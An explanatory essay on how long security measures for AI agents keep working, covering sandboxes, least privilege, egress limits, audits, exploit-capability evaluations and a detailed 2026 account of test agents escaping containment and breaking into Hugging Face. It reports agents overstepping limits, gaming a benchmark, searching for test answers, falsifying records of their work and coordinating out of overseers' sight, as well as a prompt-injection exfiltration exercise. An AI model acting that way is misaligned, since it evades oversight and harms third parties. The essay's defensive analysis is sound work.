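# Which security measures for AI agents outlast a single model generation

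## The measures, and what it means for one to last

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to run code, call online services and edit files until it reaches the goal a person has set. Because these actions directly affect real systems, developers contain agents with security measures. Engineers devised most of these measures decades before agents existed, and the models change faster than the measures do. A model generation is the period in which one level of model capability is the strongest in use. It ends when a clearly more capable model arrives, and safeguards built for the old model then have to contain the new one.

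### Five measures around one coding agent

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent. The agent has access to a shell (a program that executes typed commands), a repository (the company's source code and its history) and a package server for downloading ready-made libraries. A developer asks it to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, finds that an outdated library causes the failure, downloads a newer version, edits two files, runs the tests and submits the change.

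Every command in that sequence runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has one. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent may read files, may write only inside the project's workspace, and has no network access by default.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. For this repair, the agent must read one repository and propose a change to it. It doesn't need to publish a release or open the customer database. The company applies the rule largely through credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a service, so it would issue a token that works only for this repository. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes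 and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how narrow the right permissions can be. A user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the old permissions no longer match the task.

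Egress is data leaving a system over any network path. The company limits it with an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on the list. Here the list could contain only the package server. The limit is meant to prevent exfiltration, which is moving data out of a system without permission. At an AI developer, that data may include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model.

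Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service that logs every model call, tool call and result, so that an engineer can reconstruct a whole run afterwards. The log is append-only, so it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

In action auditing, fixed rules, another model or a person checks what an agent did or is about to do. A rule might stop any command that deletes files outside the project. A second model might read each command before the shell executes it, and a colleague might review the finished change before it is merged into the main code. A log alone does not stop any action. An auditor has to judge each action, whereas the sandbox, permissions and egress limits set in advance what the agent can reach.

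### The outsider and the agent itself

These measures address two threats. One is an outsider who steers the agent, usually by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. In the example, the text could be in the documentation of the library that the agent downloads. Checking the tool that fetches the document does not help much. Anthropic notes that a connector to a code-hosting service can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned file. The outsider also doesn't need much technical skill. Christodorescu and colleagues assembled 11 case studies of attacks on real agent products, partly to show that attackers managed without sophisticated tools.

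Malicious instructions can also arrive through an honest user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and that a classifier trained to compare actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the user had typed the request. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the exfiltration, through egress controls and file boundaries that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach.

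The other threat is an agent that takes harmful actions nobody requested. The agent need not be malicious. Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The 2026 incidents included more serious cases.

Anthropic also lists users who direct an agent to do damage out of malice or carelessness. For judging the measures, these users can be treated like outsiders who start with legitimate permissions. In all of these cases, the competence comes largely from the model. An outsider who steers an agent relies on the agent's ability to carry out the outsider's aim, so a more capable generation increases the skill behind both threats.

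### Why the model's goals can remain an open question

A reader may doubt that research on what present models want, or behave as if they want, will carry over to much stronger models trained in other ways. The measures above should still appeal to that reader, because they limit what any program can do, whatever its motives. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, and Anthropic points out that this holds whether the threat comes from a user, an attacker or a model that has found an inventive path. The company contrasts such limits with training, instructions and classifiers, which shape what an agent tends to do but not what it is able to do. On one test of resistance to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Those are good figures, but they describe a tendency,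 and nobody knows what the same test would show for a future model.

Of the five measures, the argument is strongest for withholding a credential from the agent. It is weak for having a second model audit the agent's actions, because anyone who relies on that model must assume something about its reliability, and perhaps about its goals.

A measure that assumes nothing about an agent's motives may still assume a limit to its skill. A filter that blocks a list of dangerous commands protects the company only until the agent thinks of an equivalent command that isn't on the list. Anthropic writes that less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable ones err less but are better at finding routes around "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

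Product engineers have had the same problem outside security. An agent harness is the software around a model, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the loop, the tools, the context management and the guardrails. Harnesses contain assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how one became outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in at once, so engineers added resets to the harness. They had to question that fix when they ran the same harness with the later Opus 4.5. An outdated assumption of that kind leaves some unnecessary machinery in the harness, but a security measure that depended on the missing weakness would no longer protect the system.

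### Three senses of "lasting"

People can mean different things when they call a measure a lasting investment. In the strictest sense, the measure still blocks the attack when a clearly more capable model is running. For example, if a company never gave its agent a key to the customer database, a stronger agent won't have one either, though it may be better at finding another way in.

A measure lasts in a weaker sense if it still helps but is no longer enough on its own. In one Claude Code mode, an automated check replaces many user approvals, and Anthropic says it catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. If that rate fell to half with the next model (an invented figure), the check would still be worth running, but only with another measure behind it that could handle the actions it missed.

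In the loosest sense, a measure lasts if the organisation can replace the protection itself when it fails but reuse the interfaces, records and trained staff. Anthropic's hosted agents illustrate a design that allows this. The harness that calls the model runs separately from the sandbox where code executes, and the session log connects the two. InfoQ (2026) likewise reports separate interfaces for session state and sandbox. An engineer could therefore fit a stronger sandbox without changing the logging. These descriptions come from the product's maker and the trade press, so they are evidence of an intention to make parts replaceable, but they don't show whether the parts will survive several model generations.

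These senses of lasting are easy to confuse. A company that keeps its log format and reviewers through three generations has made a sound investment, which is lasting in the loosest sense, but it may have no barrier left that would stop its current model. A measure can also keep working as designed while the people in charge loosen it to allow more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. A new generation therefore changes both the agent's skill and how much access its owners want to give it.

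### The reference monitor and the principles of 1975

Security engineers met a version of this problem when many people began to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, Anderson (1972) observed that earlier defences kept strangers out but did little against a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs. A coding agent has the same kind of access. Anderson also explained that existing systems failed so badly because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. Someone who designs a sandbox to contain a clumsy agent makes the same choice.

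Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what it may do. The panel set three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
- the system always invokes it, with no route around it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Designers most easily neglect the requirement that the monitor be small. Anderson examined GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the system suspended that check whenever the supervisor program worked on the user's behalf. Even if the supervisor counted as the monitor, its 200,000–300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify. Attack exercises could not replace verification. They can reveal flaws, but Anderson argued that when testers fail to break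 in, the system's security remains unknown.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the agent runtime, the program that executes the model's tool calls, as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. They examined four popular open-source general assistants, leaving out coding agents because developers control those more tightly. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an attack that corrupts the processing can also compromise the access controls. Several protections failed against attackers of modest ability, which shows that some measures already fall short with current models. They also found that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the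 flaws.

A language model makes a poor reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why using the concept of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If that base includes a model that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can work on the remaining 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce the policy.

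*Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew up five design principles in 1974 from his work on Multics, an early shared computer system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, expanded the list to eight. One of the eight is least privilege, which they justified first as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. That justification again requires no view about motives.

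Complete mediation means that the system checks every access for authority, and Saltzer and Schroeder included accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The start-up requirement is easy to miss. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed these three by delaying that code until after the user consented.

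Economy of mechanism is the principle that a design should be as small and simple as possible. Ordinary users do not try forbidden paths, so their use does not reveal mistakes in a protection mechanism. Someone has to find those mistakes by inspection, which works only if the mechanism is small. Allowlists are based on a related principle, fail-safe defaults. A mechanism that grants access only by explicit permission tends to fail by refusing too much, which people notice quickly, while one that lists what to forbid tends to fail by letting something through, which may go unseen.

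Saltzer and Schroeder added two ideas from physical security that they said fit computers only imperfectly. One is the work factor, which is the effort needed to defeat a measure compared with the attacker's resources. Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types one guess every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker. For many mechanisms, the work factor can't be calculated this way, because systematic attack can't defeat them and the attacker must wait for a hardware fault or search for an error in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that takes, and it is just as hard to estimate how much a model that is good at finding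 software errors shortens the search.

Compromise recording is meant to ensure that the owner finds out if a break-in succeeds. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" compares it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, and the next person to use it will see the damage. Break-ins to computers seldom leave such visible damage, and a clever intruder can undo the changes and erase the internal record of them. A log can therefore be relied on to reveal a break-in only if the intruder can't reach it and somebody reads it.

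## How to tell what a measure assumes about the attacker

Most security measures, like the four-letter password, depend on an assumption about the attacker that designers seldom write down. An engineer can identify it by stating the measure's claim as "X cannot happen unless Y" and then working out what kind of condition Y is.

### Writing down the claim

X should be an outcome that somebody wants to prevent. A reviewer cannot check a claim like "the sandbox is secure". For the software company's coding agent, a usable claim would begin "the agent cannot send the customer database to an outside address unless".

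Y takes more work. The engineer might first write "unless it gets past the egress filter", which only restates the problem. They have to keep asking how that could happen until every answer is a condition that someone could check. Perhaps the filter contains a programming error, the allowlist includes a site where anyone can upload files, or an employee would add an exception on request. The agent would also need a way to read the database.

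It matters whether "and" or "or" joins the conditions. Any one of the three exits is enough for the attacker, so the egress limit is only as strong as the easiest one. But the attacker needs both an exit and the data. If the company withholds the database credential and there is no other way to reach the data, the claim holds even with every exit open.

Each condition belongs to one of six kinds, and greater skill affects them differently.

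| For X to happen | Example of a claim | What a more skilled attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| A path or physical capacity must exist | The agent cannot query the database unless some credential for it is within reach | Nothing, if the path is really absent |
| The enforcing software must have a flaw | The agent cannot write outside its workspace unless the sandbox has a bug | Finds an existing flaw sooner |
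| The attacker must spend much time or money | An outsider cannot map the internal network unless they spend weeks on it | Pays less for the same work |
| The attacker must know something hidden | The agent cannot call an internal service unless it knows the unpublished address | Infers the secret, unless it is long and random |
| A reviewer must misunderstand an action | A harmful change cannot reach the main code unless the reviewer misreads it | Writes changes that are harder to understand |
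| A person must be deceived or tired | The agent cannot gain wider access unless an employee wrongly grants it | Makes requests that sound more convincing |

A measure is a hard barrier if it relies on a missing path or on sound software. Unless it has a flaw, it stops the attack no matter how skilled the attacker is or how long they try, as withholding a credential does. The risk is that the engineer has overlooked a path, which is a mistake about the system rather than about the attacker.

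Friction is protection that works by making an attack slow, tedious or expensive. It worked against human attackers because they get bored, expect to earn something for their time and can choose an easier target. A model does tedious work all night without slowing down, and its operator can run a hundred copies.

A secret can protect a system from more capable models if it is hard enough to guess. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a trillion of them each second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. Attackers therefore look for an error in the software that uses the key, so the protection depends on whether they can find one. An unpublished address offers much less protection, because a capable model may guess it from the names of other services or find it in an old file.

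How well review works depends on the gap in skill between the reviewer and whoever wrote the change. A company can narrow the gap by giving its reviewers a stronger model, but it has to check the gap again with each model generation. Human attention doesn't improve as models do, and people who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them carefully, whoever the attacker is.

### A simple model of repeated attempts

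A short formula shows why hard barriers and friction drift apart as skill grows. It is an illustration and can't predict real break-ins:

P = q(1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

P is the chance that the attacker gets through, q is the chance that an exploitable flaw exists, f is the chance that one attempt finds it, and n is the number of attempts. If there is a flaw, one attempt misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The outer bracket is therefore the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If there is no flaw, no attempt can succeed, which is why q multiplies the rest. The values here are invented:

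| q | f | n | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2% |

Better models raise f, the chance that an attempt finds an existing flaw, because they recognise flaws more readily. They also raise n, the number of attempts, because each attempt needs less human labour. As f and n rise, P, the attacker's chance of getting through, approaches q, the chance that the barrier is flawed. If q is 90%, an unskilled attacker with 100 attempts almost never gets through, but a skilled one with 1,000 attempts gets through 90% of the time. An unskilled attacker can raise P to 86% by paying for 30,000 attempts. If q is 2%, P can't exceed 2%, however skilled or well funded the attacker is. Work that lowers q therefore lasts, but engineers have to redo work that only lowers f or n whenever attackers improve.

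We can also use the formula to see how a good test result can mislead. Two sandbox designs could both have a P of 0.9% when the current model makes 100 attempts. One might be 90% likely to have a flaw that is very hard to find (f = 0.0001), and the other only 2% likely to have a flaw that is easier to find (f = 0.006). No test with the current model would tell them apart. If the next model raises f to 0.05 for both and makes 1,000 attempts, it gets through the first design 90% of the time and the second 2% of the time.

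The prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that real attempts are not independent. At about 0.1% per attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ of the time, or 9.5%. Attackers who adapt should do better than that, yet Anthropic measured only 5–6%. Perhaps most of the test cases resisted every attempt and a few were vulnerable. Both figures would follow if about 7.5% of the cases were vulnerable (q) and each attempt on those succeeded about 1.3% of the time (f). Two rounded numbers can't confirm that explanation, though, and a stronger attacker might find more of the cases vulnerable.

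Nobody can measure q directly for a real barrier. Small programs have fewer places for flaws, and capable people have already spent years attacking some software and helping to repair it. In Anthropic's products, established isolation software such as gVisor has been dependable, and the part that failed was an outgoing-traffic proxy that the company had built itself.

### What Claude Mythos Preview did to friction

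Evidence from 2026 suggests that f and n are both rising fast. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) tested how often two Anthropic models could write working exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to gain some power over the machine. The flaws were in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers who pursue the same improvements should expect it too.

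Mythos Preview also found zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Software's age and good reputation are therefore weaker evidence of a low q than engineers had reason to think.

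Some barriers kept the model from turning flaws into exploits. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had exploited none of them, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layered defences. But when it started with an ordinary user's access, it combined two to four flaws to take full control of the machine in nearly a dozen cases. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates a cloud provider's customers on shared hardware, and could not turn it into a working exploit. The unexploited flaws may be harmless, in which case they add nothing to q, or they may only be too hard for this model, in which case a later model will find the exploit.

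Carlini and colleagues warn that defences whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker. Such defences make an attack tedious but leave it possible, and models get through tedious steps quickly. One of their examples of a hard barrier, KASLR, is doubtful. KASLR places the kernel's code and data at random positions in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is where. The defence assumes that the attacker can't aim without knowing a hidden position. It fails when another flaw reveals that position, and the same assessment reports that Mythos Preview got past KASLR, so a designer who treats it as a hard barrier will expect too much of it.

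*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two benchmarks led by university researchers. The first gave models two hours for each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6. The testers had switched off several protections, so these figures measure skill better than danger. The second benchmark used 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and kept a sandbox around the engine's memory. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice outside that sandbox for 21 of the flaws. No other model with the same surrounding software did so for any flaw.

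Anthropic has an interest in a dramatic account of its own model, Mythos Preview. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the company had shown the model's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms, and noted that the security firm Aisle had replicated many of the published examples with smaller public models. The missing false-alarm rate matters a good deal to a defender who must sort through bug reports, but less for exploits, because an attacker can run each one and discard those that fail. If smaller public models can do much of the same work, Mythos Preview is less exceptional, but more attackers have access to these capabilities.

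### The trend at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models from several developers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model outperformed previous models and was significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives each model a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year and about 34-fold in two.

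AISI doesn't offer the curve as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its skill. To keep the results comparable, AISI also gave every model only a small amount of text to work with, which understates what the newest ones can do. The firm Lyptus Research tested models against ten security professionals and estimated a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

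Attempts are also getting cheaper, which raises n. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. A budget of $8,500 would buy 100 runs at the higher price and more than 7,000 at the lower. The cheaper model may do less well on each run, and open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on this test.

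In the autumn, Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, published results from its work with OpenAI to assess OpenAI's new model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier of difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Some attack skills can therefore improve sharply while others hardly change, and a single doubling time hides that difference.

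AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the network would have appeared to have a low q. The next generation's success showed that the ways in had been there all along and that f had been low for GPT-5.6 Sol.

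A typical successful run was not expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists AISI's many caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the goal was narrow. A router configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This error makes the result a weaker measure of skill, but it is instructive for anyone who writes security claims, because the builders wrongly believed that nobody could reach the inner network except through the outer machines.

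AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". If specialists with early access to the models misjudge them by that much, a company shouldn't plan a measure's lifetime around a guess about when models will be able to defeat it.

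### RAND's ladder of attackers

The formula describes an attacker with only two numbers, f and n. Security planners more often describe attackers by who they are and what they can spend. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, took this approach in a scale for protecting model weights from theft, which it made after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five categories of attacker, each with a matching security level. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third category and below.

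| Category and level | Attacker | Rough limit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level organisations | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
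| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND asked experts how feasible each known way of stealing weights would be for each category of attacker, and revised the scores through further rounds of comment and workshops. It then listed the measures that each security level requires. The five categories mark thresholds on a continuum rather than separate groups of attackers.

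An AI agent inside a company fits RAND's scale badly, because it starts with legitimate access like an insider in the third category, but its budget may put it in the first. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost less than the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur and took less than a day. Zero Energy had no defenders and did not involve stealing weights, so the result doesn't place the model on the scale, but it does show that an attacker's money and headcount have become poor guides to skill. RAND's scores also reflect what experts thought human attackers could do in 2024, and a cheap model can give attackers in a low category a technique that used to require a high one.

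In other respects, the scale overstates what an agent can do. The upper categories include people who can break into a building, recruit an employee or use the legal powers of a state. An agent can't carry a disk out of a data centre, though it could ask somebody to. Its owner can also record everything it does through its tools and switch it off, which no employer can do with a human insider.

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. An agent could delete backups or plant a fault in the company's code without stealing anything, and a company could reach level 4 without having considered either. The levels still give people a common way to describe how much protection weights need. An engineer still has to write out and classify the "unless" for each measure on RAND's list to find out whether it would stop an agent.

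### Paths that nobody listed

Research on containing very capable AI raises a harder problem for the test. A person writes the list of conditions, and a far more capable system may find one that the person left out.

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy asked how to confine an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside without permission, through either ordinary or covert channels. A covert channel passes information through something not meant for communication. For instance, one program might vary how heavily it uses a shared processor while another measures the slowdown. Such channels don't appear on a plan of the network. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy considered how to test a system of human-level or greater intelligence when its motives and abilities are unknown. The testers have to build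 a secure container before they begin, without knowing what it must withstand.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) goes further and offers a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any harmless program T, one could write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so the procedure could tell whether any such T ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

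The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof establishes. The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that approves only the programs it can verify and refuses all others, including many harmless ones. The argument doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to the simple software of the 1950s. Engineers have since proved useful facts about many particular programs. The result limits audits that work by predicting what an action will do. A sandbox without a network connection doesn't rely on predicting what the program inside will do, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

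Unlisted paths remain a concern because nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete. Zero Energy's builders missed a path in a network they had designed themselves. The practical response is to have fewer paths. Suppose an agent can reach 20 services, each with an independent 2% chance of an exploitable flaw (again an invented figure). The chance that at least one is exploitable is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With three services it is about 6%. An engineer can reduce the risk this way without knowing what the flaws might be.

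Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice after the Zero Energy result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to remove internet access from services that don't need it and to take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, and cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

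Physical limits also constrain an attacker who has found a path that nobody listed. A hidden channel's limited bandwidth protects large secrets, because one terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to send at 1,000 bits per second. It does little for small secrets such as passwords, which the same channel could carry in under a second.

How far engineers can lower q depends on how many flaws there are to find. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described the more optimistic of two possibilities, in which models are a step beyond human ability and face a "huge but finite pool of flaws". Each repair then lowers q for good, provided new code doesn't refill the pool, and defenders with strong models can eventually get ahead. But in April 2026, software maintainers had fully patched fewer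 than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

In the pessimistic case, every new model can exploit classes of flaw that nobody had imagined. A barrier's q would then rise even if the barrier stayed the same, because a weakness counts as exploitable only once somebody can exploit it. The evidence doesn't settle whether this is the case. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are of familiar types, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which fits the view that the pool of flaws is finite. But AISI saw the newer models devise their own techniques on Zero Energy, which gives the pessimistic case some support. If that case is right, repairing known flaws would help less, but removing an unneeded service would still work, because even an unimagined kind of flaw can occur only in running code.

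## What held and what failed when agents broke containment in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was an unplanned test of a full set of ordinary security measures against very capable models. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts, so we can compare the assumption behind each measure with what the agents did.

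### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes during training and testing. It intended many of these runs to have no internet access and no contact between agents. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself, and many used the same credential for it. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages.

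On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. It left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the service. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know the board existed.

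OpenAI had a second chance to notice in June. According to its technical report, agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service to post messages to each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter limits and resumed its tests on 7 July.

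Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Over the next few days they collected credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

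Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI began to understand its part only after an alert on 19 July about unusual credential use. The next day its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

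The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working exploits. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The security measures had to stop the same actions whatever the motive.

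Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed.

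### Measures that held

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet, even though it had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then went through the package service, which OpenAI had left in place. The agent's skill helped it find this path but could not restore the direct connection that OpenAI had removed.

Some of the repairs to the package service also held. After the rebuild, several attempts to reach outside addresses failed, and so did attempts on 9 July to regain administrator rights. Agents regained those rights on 13 July through a different flaw.

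Narrow permissions limited at least one agent inside Hugging Face. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken a temporary credential from a server. The credential let it read information about that server and the program on it, but Hugging Face's systems refused its broader requests. Other agents found a credential that led to administrator-level access, so the protection depended on which credentials each server held.

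Modal, a cloud provider, kept its customers separate from one another. Agents took over one customer's application, which required no login, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal has said this did not compromise its platform or its isolation.

Both companies also had enough records to reconstruct the events. OpenAI found that some agents tried to alter the records of their own work, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Both findings can be true if the logs accurately preserved entries that were already misleading.

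Hugging Face detected the intruders with the help of an AI model that sorts its security signals, but by then they had spread through several systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, and the company advises others to have one ready before an incident.

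### Zero-days, poor configuration and warnings without a response

The other measures failed for different reasons. If we write each measure as a claim of the form "X cannot happen unless Y", we can see how Y came true.

| Claim behind the measure | How the condition came true | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cannot reach the internet unless the package service has a flaw | The service had several unknown flaws | Zero-days |
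| Agents cannot contact each other unless they share a place to write | They shared the package service | Design |
| An agent cannot take over the host machine unless the machine's software has a flaw | The software had a publicly known flaw | Missed repair |
| An agent cannot control a group of machines unless an account within reach has that power | Some accounts had more access than they needed | Misconfiguration |
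| Nobody can act as a Hugging Face user without knowing the user's credential | Users had exposed credentials online | Lost secret |
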